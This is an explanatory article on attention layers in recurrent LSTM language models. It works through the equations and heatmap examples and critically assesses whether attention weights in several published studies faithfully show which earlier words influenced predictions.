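# Attention weights in recurrent language models: what they show about the use of earlier words, and when they mislead

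## What is an attention weight in a recurrent language model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are whole words in most older models and often pieces of words in current ones. A recurrent language model computes these probabilities from a state, a list of numbers that it updates after each token. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers added an attention layer to many of these models. The layer assigns each earlier position in the text a weight between 0 and 1. Authors often print these weights as a heatmap, a grid of shaded squares, and readers tend to take the dark squares as the reason the model predicted the next word.

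Most of those models were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that is now largely historical. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, covers LSTMs in its second volume, well after transformers, which replaced recurrence with attention. Recurrence has returned in hybrid models such as Jamba, Falcon-H1 and Qwen3.5, which combine recurrent and attention layers.

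### The recurrent state

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, their chapter on recurrent networks, use the text "thanks for all the" and the question of how probable "fish" is as the next word. The tokens before the one to be predicted are its history, whether a person typed them or the model generated them a moment earlier. The simplest recurrent model handles the history with two formulas:

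$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current token, a learned vector for that word. The matrices $U$, $W$ and $V$ are also learned, and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The hidden state $h_t$ is a vector that depends on the current token and the previous hidden state, which depended on the one before it, so in principle it can carry information from every token back to the first. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and $\hat{y}_t$ holds one probability for each word in the vocabulary.

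Training adjusts the matrices to raise the probability of the word that really came next. The usual measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the true words of a text it had not trained on:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Lower is better. A model that gave every true next word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, as if it were picking blindly among sixty equally likely words. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, worked with an LSTM that reached about 59 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. (Jing and Xu (2019), in *A Survey on Neural Network Language Models*, write the formula with powers and logarithms of 2, which gives the same number.)

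Simple recurrent networks are hard to train over long stretches of text. The error signal that training passes backwards through the sequence shrinks on the way, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as a remedy in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). An LSTM has a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, which passes from step to step mainly by multiplication with a gate and addition of new content. Gates are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. A gate value of 1 passes everything through, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) puts it, and a value of 0 passes nothing. In the form common in language modelling the equations are:

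$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{new content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{memory cell}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
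\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. The 1997 design had no forget gate; a later paper added it, according to the history in *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015). Greff and colleagues also removed or changed one component at a time in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate was one of the two most important components.

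That same gate is a large part of why old information fades. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, work out a stripped-down case: no input arrives after step $t_0$, and nothing leaks back in through the hidden state. The cell update then reduces to repeated multiplication by a constant forget value $f$:

$$c_t = f^{\,t-t_0} \odot c_{t_0}, \qquad T = -\frac{1}{\log f}$$

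$T$ is the number of tokens over which the content shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A unit with a forget value of 0.9 has a $T$ of roughly 9.5 and keeps 35 percent of its content after ten tokens and half of one percent after fifty. At 0.99, it would keep about 60 percent after fifty. Real text does supply input at every step, so for trained models Mahto and colleagues estimate $T$ from the average forget value on test sentences. They find a broad spread of timescales among the units of an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, with some units losing a word almost at once and a few retaining it for a long time.

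The other constraint is size. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, stress that an LSTM computes each state from only the previous state and the new token. Any information the model later uses from the opening sentence must therefore survive every update in between, in vectors of fixed length.

Attention came from recurrent machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a model that kept one vector per source word, because a single fixed-length vector worked poorly for long sentences. Researchers then added attention to language models so that a prediction could use an early word directly, without relying on what the recurrent state had kept of it.

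### One prediction, step by step

Suppose the model has just processed "thanks for all the" and is about to predict the next word. The description here follows the plain form of attention that *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) presents before modifying it.

The LSTM has produced four hidden states, one per word. The latest, $h_4$, belongs to "the" and is the current state. The earlier three go into the memory, the set of stored vectors over which the model computes attention. Daniluk and colleagues keep a sliding window of the last few states, while Salton, Ross and Kelleher (2017), in *Attentive Language Models*, keep every state since the start of the sentence.

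Next the model gives each stored vector a score by comparing it with the current state:

$$e_{t,i} = v^{\top}\tanh(W_s h_i + W_q h_t)$$

The vector $v$ and the two matrices are parameters, learned together with all the model's other parameters by training it only to predict the next word. The training data don't label which earlier words should get a high score. In the terminology that later became standard, $h_t$ is the query, and the stored vector is both the key, which the model compares with the query, and the value, which it retrieves.

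Softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(e_{t,i})}{\sum_{j}\exp(e_{t,j})}$$

Suppose the scores for "thanks", "for" and "all" are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. In this form of attention, the weights always sum to 1, even when the prediction needs nothing from the memory.

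The weights then mix the stored vectors into one, the context vector:

$$z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, h_i$$

In the example $z_4$ is 0.67 times the vector for "thanks", plus 0.24 times the one for "for", plus 0.09 times the one for "all". The model combines this mixture with the current hidden state and makes its prediction from the result:

$$h^{*}_t = \tanh(W_z z_t + W_h h_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y h^{*}_t + b)$$

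An attention weight is one stored vector's share in the weighted sum $z_t$. A weight of 67 percent on *thanks* does not mean that 67 percent of the prediction came from *thanks*, because the output also depends on the term $W_h h_t$ in the last formula. This term is the direct path, which carries the current hidden state to the output without passing through attention, so the heatmap has no square for it. How much $z_t$ and $h_t$ each contribute depends on $W_z$, $W_h$ and the vectors themselves, none of which a heatmap displays.

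Other models combine the two differently. Mei, Bansal and Walter (2016), in *Coherent Dialogue with Attention-based Language Models*, add the two terms without the tanh. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2016), in *Recurrent Memory Networks for Language Modeling*, got their best results in most cases with an additional set of gates that controls the mixture element by element. Cheng and colleagues put attention inside the recurrence, replacing the previous state in the LSTM equations with weighted sums of old hidden states and old memory cells. A weight in their model affects the next state and, through it, every later prediction, so it is even harder to tie one weight to one output word.

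### What goes into the memory, and what sets the score

Each square in a heatmap is labelled with a word, but the vector that the label stands for differs from model to model. Tran and colleagues store embeddings of the fifteen most recent words, including the current one, with one learned table for the keys and another for the values. A word has the same stored vectors wherever it occurs, so a weight on "thanks" is a weight on that word itself, though an optional extra term lets position affect the score.

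Daniluk and colleagues store hidden states, as do Salton and colleagues. The vector at the position of "all" therefore summarizes "thanks for all", probably with the emphasis on the end, and a large weight on it could be due to any of the three words. Mei and colleagues store the embedding and the hidden state together as one long vector. A single weight covers both parts, so it doesn't show which of them was useful.

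The score can vary as well. In the formula above it depends on $h_t$, so the model scores the whole memory afresh at each step. A query-free score leaves the current state out:

$$e_i = v^{\top}\tanh(W_s h_i)$$

Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, proposed this query-free scoring as a simplification of the translation model's attention. They wanted a single vector to summarize a whole sequence, so they had no current state to compare each position with. Salton and colleagues tried both scores in their Attentive RNN-LM, an LSTM language model. They describe the query-free weight as a position's "absolute relevance" and the state-dependent weight as its "relative relevance".

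(The tanh in the state-dependent formula is doing real work, incidentally. Without it, $W_q h_t$ would add the same amount to every score, softmax would cancel that amount, and the weights would be query-free after all.)

Query-free weights still change from one prediction to the next, which can make them look more responsive than they are. When the model goes on to process "fish", the state for "the" is added to the memory. If its score is 2, the exponentials add up to 18.50 instead of 11.11, and the weights become 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The weight on "Thanks" drops from 0.67 to 0.40, although its score and stored vector have not changed. Salton and colleagues describe this effect, in which the scores stay the same and softmax redistributes the weight as new states arrive.

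The ratio between two old weights does not change at all. Dividing one by the other removes the common denominator:

$$\frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{\alpha_{t,j}} = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\exp(e_j)} = \exp(e_i - e_j)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so as long as the stored states stay the same, "thanks" will have 2.72 times the weight of "for" at every later step, whatever the next word is. A query-free layer therefore cannot give more weight to the subject of a sentence when a verb is due and more to the verb when an object is due. The score at position $i$ reflects the words before it, because the hidden state summarises them, but later words cannot change it.

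A state-dependent score removes that restriction. After "fish", the scores of "thanks" and "for" could be 0 and 2, which would reverse their order. Only this kind of score lets a heatmap show that different predictions used different parts of the same history.

### Reading a heatmap

The heatmap below shows the example, with numbers in place of shading. As in the model of Salton and colleagues, the scores are computed without a query, and the memory excludes the current position.

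| Word to predict | thanks | for | all | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.00 | | | |
| the | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |
| fish | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
| the word after "fish" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Each row holds the weights for one prediction. They sum to 1 and can be compared as shares of the same context vector. Each column follows one earlier word through successive predictions, and its entries have no fixed sum. Comparisons down a column need care because the rows have different numbers of entries. A weight of 0.10 is well below an even share in a row of three entries, but three times an even share in a row of thirty.

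The first row shows 1.00 because the memory held only one vector, so that square would be fully dark whatever the model had learned. Salton and colleagues leave the number out of such squares in their plots. The row for "fish" has no entry for "the", the word immediately before it. The hidden state for "the" is the current one and reaches the output by the direct path, so the missing entry doesn't mean that "the" played no part.

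The constant ratio is also visible in the weights for "Thanks" and "for", which are about 2.7 to 1 in every row that has both, apart from rounding. The last row determines all the others. For example, dividing its first three entries by their sum gives the row for "fish". So a query-free heatmap for a thirty-word sentence has hundreds of squares but only one independent number per stored word. Its rows repeat one fixed ranking, though they can look like a record of many separate decisions.

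Papers plot attention weights in different ways, so the caption is worth reading. Salton and colleagues put the input words on the horizontal axis and the words to predict on the vertical one, with black for a weight of 1. Bahdanau and colleagues put the source sentence on the horizontal axis and the translation on the vertical one, but use white for 1 and black for 0. Tran and colleagues print samples with the history running vertically and the most recent word at the bottom. Mei and colleagues shade the words of a dialogue instead of drawing a grid, and print the dialogue again for each generated word. A language model's grid is triangular because later words do not exist yet, while a translation grid is a full rectangle because the whole source sentence is available from the start.

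### From a large weight to an explanation

Translation heatmaps did a lot to make attention weights look like explanations. When the model of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weights for "zone" fell on "Area", and the weights for the next words moved backward through the English phrase, matching French word order. Anyone who knows both languages can check these matches against a dictionary. A language model instead predicts the next word of a text, which has no such counterpart among the earlier words. Several earlier words may make "fish" likely, or none in particular, so a reader who finds the heatmap sensible is mostly comparing it with a guess about which words mattered.

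Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe this difficulty by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. To show that an explanation can have one property without the other, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with such a system because sensible-looking highlights would tip them off to correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached those answers. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. They add that people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would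 not need the explanation.

They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up. That seems right for attention, since the weights may be more faithful for one model and task than for another. There is still no settled way to measure the degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through indirect tests, whose results vary with the task and the model.

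One such test starts from influence: how much the prediction changes when someone removes or alters an earlier word. For a single word $w_i$ and a next word $w_t$, a simple version is

$$\log P(w_t \mid \text{history}) - \log P(w_t \mid \text{history without } w_i)$$

A large positive value means the word supported the prediction. In a recurrent model, removing a word changes every hidden state after it, so the measure includes the word's influence through both attention and the direct path.

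Earlier words can influence a recurrent model's predictions even when it has no attention layer. Khandelwal and colleagues measured this influence in an LSTM without one, averaging over whole development sets, which are texts kept out of training. Cutting the history to the most recent 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank, or 250 on a set of Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity by only about 1 percent, so the model was using roughly 200 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing those words with random text did. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that the model never trained on damaged text, so part of any drop in performance may come from the oddness of the input, and they treat their figures as upper bounds.

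The people who built attention models mostly assumed that a word's weight showed its influence. Bahdanau and colleagues write that a weight reflects the "importance" of a stored vector for the next state and the next word, and they later interpret the same weights as showing which source positions mattered more. Mei and colleagues present their heatmaps as showing which words of a dialogue are important for generating each new word. Tran and colleagues hoped the weights would reveal what the LSTM itself retains over time. This is a larger inference, because the vectors in their memory come from separate tables and never passed through the LSTM. Teaching has become more careful, and lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) introduce attention with a warning that correlation is not causation.

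All these readings assume that a large attention weight marks a word that influenced the prediction. But removing a word with a large weight might leave the prediction almost unchanged, and removing one with a tiny weight might change it substantially.

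## Which earlier words do the weights pick out?

Two studies in 2016 examined where large attention weights fall. Tran and colleagues averaged the weights of their Recurrent Memory Network over whole test sets, while Liu, Chuang and Lee (2016), in *Attention-Based Memory Selection Recurrent Network for Language Modeling*, studied ten sentences. In both models, large weights often fell on words that a linguist would also connect with the next word, such as a verb seven words back that still lacks its particle. The test-set averages are much better evidence of this pattern than the ten sentences, but neither study's weights show that those words influenced the prediction.

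### A memory of fifteen words

Tran and colleagues built their network partly so that people could inspect it through its memory block, which compares the LSTM's hidden state $h_t$ with the embeddings of the last fifteen words.

Each word's key $m_i$ and value $c_i$ come from the block's two embedding tables, and an optional position matrix adds a learned vector $\tau_i$ for each of the fifteen places:

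$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\big((m_i + \tau_i)^{\top} h_t\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((m_j + \tau_j)^{\top} h_t\big)}, \qquad z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, c_i$$

The position matrix lets the score favor recent positions over older ones, whatever words occupy them. Without it, two occurrences of the same word in the window would get exactly the same weight, because they have the same key.

A gate then combines the context vector $z_t$ with the hidden state. Tran and colleagues worried that plain addition might overwrite what the LSTM had kept from the distant past, so they used these formulas instead:

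$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= \sigma(W_u z_t + U_u h_t), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r z_t + U_r h_t)\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh\big(W z_t + U (r_t \odot h_t)\big)\\
h^{*}_t &= (1 - u_t) \odot h_t + u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Where an entry of $u_t$ is near 0, that entry of the output is close to the LSTM's hidden state, and the context vector adds almost nothing to it, even if the heatmap shows large attention weights. Tran and colleagues published the attention weights without the gate values, so readers can't tell at which steps the context vector affected the output much.

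They trained on about a million sentences in each of three languages, choosing German and Italian for their large vocabularies and complex agreement. The table gives test perplexities for some of their models. For most of the attention analysis, they used the model in the last row, which has both the position matrix and the gate.

| Model | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model (counts of short word sequences) | 225.8 | 167.5 | 219.0 |
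| Memory network without an LSTM | 169.3 | 127.5 | 188.2 |
| LSTM, one layer | 135.8 | 108.0 | 145.1 |
| LSTM, three layers | 125.1 | 106.5 | 136.6 |
| LSTM with memory block | 118.6 | 88.9 | 128.8 |

The gain is largest in Italian, where even the best plain LSTM, with two layers, reached only 105.9. The network also did well on a test of 1,040 sentences from Sherlock Holmes novels, each missing one word, with five candidates to fill the gap. The test's designers meant it to defeat models that use only nearby words. With vectors of the same size, the LSTM picked the right word 56.0 percent of the time and the network with a memory block 64.3 percent. A larger version of the network with a memory block reached 69.2 percent.

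Better prediction does not show that the weights pick out useful words, though. The gain may come from extra parameters. In German, the two tables add about 28 million learned numbers (two vectors of 128 entries for each of 111,000 words), whereas another LSTM layer of that width adds about 0.13 million. Direct access to earlier words may also help without weighting some more than others. *Self-Attentive Residual Decoder for Neural Machine Translation* (Miculicich Werlen, Pappas and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Wikipedia text by feeding the embeddings of all earlier words into the output of an LSTM language model. A plain average lowered perplexity from 85.2 to 80.2, and learned weights did no better, at 80.4. Every model had the same number of parameters.

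The network was also a weak model by the standards of the following year. It reached a perplexity of 123.5 on the Penn Treebank, against 126.1 for a three-layer LSTM trained the same way. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) reached 58.3 on that corpus with a carefully tuned ordinary LSTM. The two setups differ in several ways (for example, Tran and colleagues reset the LSTM between sentences), but the gap is too large to ignore. An LSTM that predicts much better might keep more of the history in its own state, and the memory might then serve a different purpose.

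### Near words, far words and even weights

Averaged over the test data, the attention weight is highest on the current word and decreases toward older positions. If the weight were spread evenly over the fifteen positions, each would get 0.067. The plot's scale goes up to about 0.25. Tran and colleagues were not surprised by this pattern, since n-gram models predict fairly well from the last few words alone.

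They also compared this network with a variant that has a second LSTM on top of the memory block. The variant's weights concentrate more on the most recent words. They attribute this to the second LSTM, which can carry older information so that the memory block doesn't have to. But the variant also lacks the position matrix, so either difference could be responsible.

Averages can hide how the weights vary between individual predictions, so Tran and colleagues drew 100 words at random from the test data for each language and plotted the fifteen weights behind each prediction. In many cases the last word gets the largest weight, and in some a word far back gets a clearly visible weight. For many other predictions the weights are spread evenly over the whole window. Tran and colleagues suggest that in these cases the LSTM state may already contain enough to predict the next word.

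That guess is reasonable, but the weights alone can't confirm it. Evenly spread weights still produce a context vector, the average of fifteen word vectors, and the result of Miculicich Werlen and colleagues suggests that such an average can be useful, perhaps as a rough indication of the topic. If the LSTM state were sufficient, we would expect the gate to block the context vector at those steps, so gate values could have settled the question.

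### The verb and its particle

To study the distant cases, Tran and colleagues ran the model on their German development and test sentences, about 400,000 tokens, and collected every prediction where the weight concentrated on a word more than six positions back. Many of the resulting pairs of predicted and earlier words are easy to explain. German has separable verbs, whose particle can move to the end of the clause, so *abhängen* ("to depend") becomes *hängt ... ab*. In one test sentence, about how far a strategy depends on the accuracy of some assumptions, *hängt* occurs seven words before the end. When the next word was *ab*, the model gave the largest weight to *hängt*.

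In another sentence, the weight fell on *Schlüsselrolle* ("key role"), nine words before *spielen* ("play"), the verb that completes the fixed expression. Other pairs include *findet ... statt* ("takes place") and *kehrte ... zurück* ("came back") in German, and *latitudine* and *longitudine* ("latitude" and "longitude") and *sposò* and *figli* ("married" and "children") in Italian.

Tran and colleagues list the model's five most probable next words beside three of these examples. If the logarithms are natural ones, *ab* had a probability of about 17 percent and *und* ("and") about 12 percent, so the prediction of the particle was far from certain. In the Italian example, the weight is on *insignito* ("awarded"), eight words before *titolo* ("title"). But the model gave the highest probability to *sacro* ("holy"), about four times that of *titolo*, presumably because the text had just named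 Emperor Leopold I and "of the Holy Roman Empire" was a likely continuation.

In the Italian example, as in other such heatmaps, the model computes one set of weights at each step, before predicting a word, and uses the same context vector to compute the probability of every word in the vocabulary. The row's label, "titolo", comes from the text. The model uses the same weight on *insignito* to compute the probabilities of both *sacro* and *titolo*, so a reader who explains the weight by the word that followed is relying on information the model did not have.

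Tran and colleagues considered a dull explanation for the distant pairs, namely that the model had merely memorized words that often occur together. For each distance they computed how often the pairs had occurred together in the training data, on average:

| Distance in words | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency | 54 | 63 | 42 | 67 | 87 | 47 | 67 | 44 | 24 |

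They found no correlation between frequency and distance and concluded that the network does more than memorize frequent pairs.

The table hardly supports that conclusion. It compares attended pairs at different distances, but it should compare the word with the largest weight to the other fourteen words in the same window. If the attended word were usually the one in the window that most often accompanies the next word in the training data, memorized pairs would explain the weights at every distance. Tran and colleagues also searched for linguistic patterns among the high-frequency pairs, so their examples are frequent because of how they were selected.

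### Weights by grammatical relation

Their best evidence is a grid of attention weights from the whole German and Italian test sets, grouped by distance and by the grammatical relation between the attended word and the next word. They identified these relations, such as a noun being the subject of a verb, by running automatic parsers over the test sentences. They then compared the weights for each relation with the average weight at the same distance. This comparison matters because nearby words get large weights anyway and many grammatical relations are short.

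The nearest positions still have the largest weights for most relations. At long distances, several relations stand out from the average:

- In German, the clearest case is the verb whose separable particle comes next, which agrees with *hängt ... ab*. Others are the auxiliary before a participle (*hat ... gesagt*, "has said"), the conjunction before a clause-final verb (*dass ... sollten*, "that ... should"), and verbs like *versucht* ("tries") before the infinitive they govern.
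- In Italian, large weights fall on words that take the next word as an argument, complement or object, and on the subject when its verb comes next.

Some words with high weights are only indirectly linked to the word being predicted. In a sentence like *spielen die Kinder im Garten und singen* ("the children play in the garden and sing"), the weight on *Kinder* is high when the model predicts *singen*, although the parser connects the two only through the first verb, *spielen*. The training data contained no grammatical labels, so the model must have learned these associations by predicting words.

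This regular association was measured over many sentences in two languages, so it would be hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of examples. However, the printed grid covers only ten relations per language, ones that often span long distances, and it shows averages as shades without giving the number of cases behind each. It also groups distances from 4 to 15 words into three bins, so a relation that tends to fall at the near end of a bin will look stronger than it is.

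A more serious problem is that the model may give verbs large weights at every step. The words that govern a particle, an infinitive or an object are mostly verbs, so all these relations would then stand out even if the weights took no account of what came next. One could test this by following the weight on *hängt* through the sentence to see whether it rises when the particle is due.

Such a rise would also be evidence about the LSTM's hidden state. The key for *hängt* is the same at every step, so apart from the word's place in the window, only the hidden state can change its score. If the score rose just before *ab*, the state would probably still carry some trace of an unfinished verb. Tran and colleagues do conclude that the hidden state captures much of the structure of text. This fits a little awkwardly with their explanation of even weights, which is that the model needs the memory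 least when the LSTM state already has the information. Both could be true if the state retains that some separable verb is unfinished and the memory supplies which one, but that is speculation.

### The same question with hidden states in the memory

Liu and colleagues used a different memory. Their Attention-based Memory Selection network stores the LSTM's hidden states from the start of the sentence up to the position before the current one. It computes a query $q_t$ from the current state, along with a vector $g_t$ of numbers between 0 and 1 that turns individual dimensions of the stored states up or down:

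$$e_{t,i} = (g_t \odot h_i)^{\top} q_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\,(g_t \odot h_i)$$

This selection of dimensions is new, and on Chinese news text attention helped only when combined with it. A plain LSTM had a perplexity of 94.0, attention without selection raised it to 102.0, and attention with selection lowered it to 86.9. On the Penn Treebank the three figures were 143.3, 134.1 and 133.4, so nearly all of the gain there came from attention itself. The Recurrent Memory Network, which Liu and colleagues trained on the same data, did better on the Penn Treebank (123.3) but much worse on the Chinese text (121.3).

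They also tried a penalty on spread-out weights, on the theory that only a few earlier words are relevant to any prediction. The penalty helped on the Penn Treebank and hurt on the other two corpora, and they concluded that the theory is probably not very accurate. This gives some support to the idea that a model can use even weights like those in the other network.

When they inspected the weights, they found large ones in four situations:

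- **Triggers.** A Chinese sentence mentions Western Sahara twice, and at the second mention the weight falls on the first.
- **Causes.** Poisonous snakes receive weight when the model is about to predict words for the severe challenge they pose to a team.
- **Phrases.** The beginning of "on amounts of" receives weight when the end is due.
- **Grammar.** In "these rate indications are", a plural noun receives weight before "are".

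The grammar example shows why hidden states make a weight harder to read. The stored state for "indications" also reflects "these", which is plural too, so a large weight there could be retrieving the number of either word. The Recurrent Memory Network avoids this ambiguity by storing word embeddings. (The query still depends on the whole history, so the context can influence how large the weight is, but not what the weight retrieves.)

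The same example also conflicts with the equations Liu and colleagues give. Under those equations, when the model predicts "are", the state for "indications" is the current state, which the memory excludes, so "indications" should have had no attention weight. Either the labels in the plot are off by one position, or the program differed from the equations. The phrase example has the same problem, since "amounts" comes directly before "of". If the memory held embeddings, such an error would at least concern a definite word. But it holds hidden states, and the state one position later contains much the same information, so a plot with this error could easily look just as sensible.

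Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured how much hidden states blend the words together. They used LSTM text classifiers that read in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information from the entire text. For every position, they computed what the classifier would predict from that hidden state alone. On a set of news articles with two categories, the average position gave a probability of 0.89. Most positions therefore already contained the answer, including those of words unrelated to it, so a high attention weight on a word was weak evidence that the information came from that word.

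They then added a training penalty that kept each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. The average fell to 0.62, while accuracy dropped by only about one point. The figure for news articles does not carry over directly to a language model that reads in one direction, because such a model blends less and has to predict individual words. But both kinds of model blend words because each word's state is computed partly from the previous word's state.

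Storing embeddings makes it clearer which word each weight refers to, but leaves the LSTM to compute what the words mean in context. An embedding table has one vector for each spelling, so *sein* has the same key as a verb ("to be") and as a pronoun ("his"), and a word has the same key whether or not it is negated. Hidden states can differ between these uses.

### Ten chosen sentences

The four patterns Liu and colleagues describe are plausible, and three of them resemble what Tran and colleagues found. But it is unclear how widely they hold, because of how Liu and colleagues selected their examples. They computed the perplexity of every sentence under their model and under the plain LSTM, and chose ten of the sentences where their model improved most. They highlighted only the words whose weight exceeded a threshold, and printed four of the ten sentences.

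Looking at the most improved sentences is a sensible way to find out what attention can contribute, but it does not show how often attention helps or what the weights look like when the model does no better than the LSTM. The threshold, whose value Liu and colleagues do not give, removes the medium-sized weights that might not have fit the pattern.

There are also many word pairs from which to choose examples. A sentence of 21 words, the average length in the Penn Treebank, contains 210 pairs of a word and an earlier word, and ten such sentences contain 2,100. Even if the large weights were placed at random, some would fall on a repeated name, a noun before its verb or the first half of a phrase. Causal links are even easier to find, since a reader can see one between many pairs of content words in the same sentence.

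Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe this as a general weakness of visual inspection. Inspecting pictures invites cherry-picking, even when unintended, and people can see in a picture what they already believed. In their main example, from image recognition, several popular methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave nearly the same result after researchers reset the network's parameters to random values. The highlights followed the edges of objects, which people find meaningful anyway. Leavitt and Morcos still see a place for intuition and pictures, but they want researchers to turn what they see into a hypothesis that could fail, and then test it quantitatively.

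The habit has continued since LSTMs fell out of wide use. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, reports that many results about the inner workings of neural networks still rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that attention fails all three of their standards: that a claim can be proved wrong, that others can reproduce it, and that it predicts new behavior.

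That verdict seems fair for the ten sentences but is too harsh for the grid of grammatical relations. The claim that verbs with a separable particle get more than the average weight at the same distance could have turned out false, and anyone can check it on new text or with a newly trained model. But it has not been compared with other explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such a comparison for all findings of this kind, because several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. The Recurrent Memory Network would probably pass a comparison with a random network. Its parameters start out between −0.05 and 0.05, so before training all scores are close to zero and the weights are almost even. The pattern in the grid must therefore come from training. A comparison with a model that has a fixed preference for verbs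 would be a harder test.

Neither Tran and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues removed the attended words to see whether the prediction changed. Some later researchers have both examined attention weights and altered the input. To find out whether transformer models use the worked examples in a mathematics prompt, Cheng, Pan and colleagues plotted attention weights and replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" (*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2025). Accuracy hardly fell in most settings.

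In the *hängt ... ab* example, deleting *hängt* from the sentence would very likely make *ab* less probable, but the same would happen in an LSTM without attention, because the recurrent state also carries information about the verb. To find out what the large weight contributed, one would have to remove *hängt* only from the memory block and still give the LSTM the full sentence.

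## Do the weights follow grammatical relations without being taught to?

The Recurrent Memory Network's large weights on distant verbs suggest that attention weights follow grammatical relations without being taught to. But an LSTM computed that network's queries, and the LSTM's memory cell may carry much of the same grammatical information without attention. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, reduced this overlap by pairing attention with a weaker recurrent layer. Their model's largest weight fell on a verb's subject more often than chance, although the training data did not mark subjects as the words to attend to.

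### One attention head on a weak recurrent layer

Timkey and Linzen wanted to model human reading. According to cue-based retrieval theories, people can keep only one to three items in focus at a time, so a reader who reaches a verb has to fetch its subject from memory. The verb supplies cues such as "subject" and "plural", and the reader retrieves the item that best matches them. Attention works similarly, with the query as the cues and the keys as the features of the stored items.

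Transformers fit the theory badly in one respect: they compute many sets of attention weights in parallel. Each set comes from a separate attention head, which has its own queries, keys and values. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 144 heads, which would mean 144 retrievals for every word.

The model of Timkey and Linzen, the cue-based retrieval RNN, has a single head. It computes a query from the embedding of the current word and the previous hidden state, then compares the query with the keys of all earlier positions:

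$$q_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^{\top}k_i)}{\sum_{j<t}\exp(q_t^{\top}k_j)}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{i<t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i$$

$F$ is a small feedforward network. The sum leaves out the current position because, in the theory, the current word is already in focus and needs no retrieval. Two further layers combine the context vector $z_t$ with the current word's embedding and the query, and the model splits the result into three vectors: the hidden state $h_t$, the key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$. The model uses $h_t$ to predict the next word and passes it to the next step, and it adds $k_t$ and $v_t$ to the memory.

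The model computes each key and value after the attention step, so the vectors stored for "handle" can include information it retrieved while reading "handle". The word labels on a heatmap are therefore as imprecise here as in models that store hidden states.

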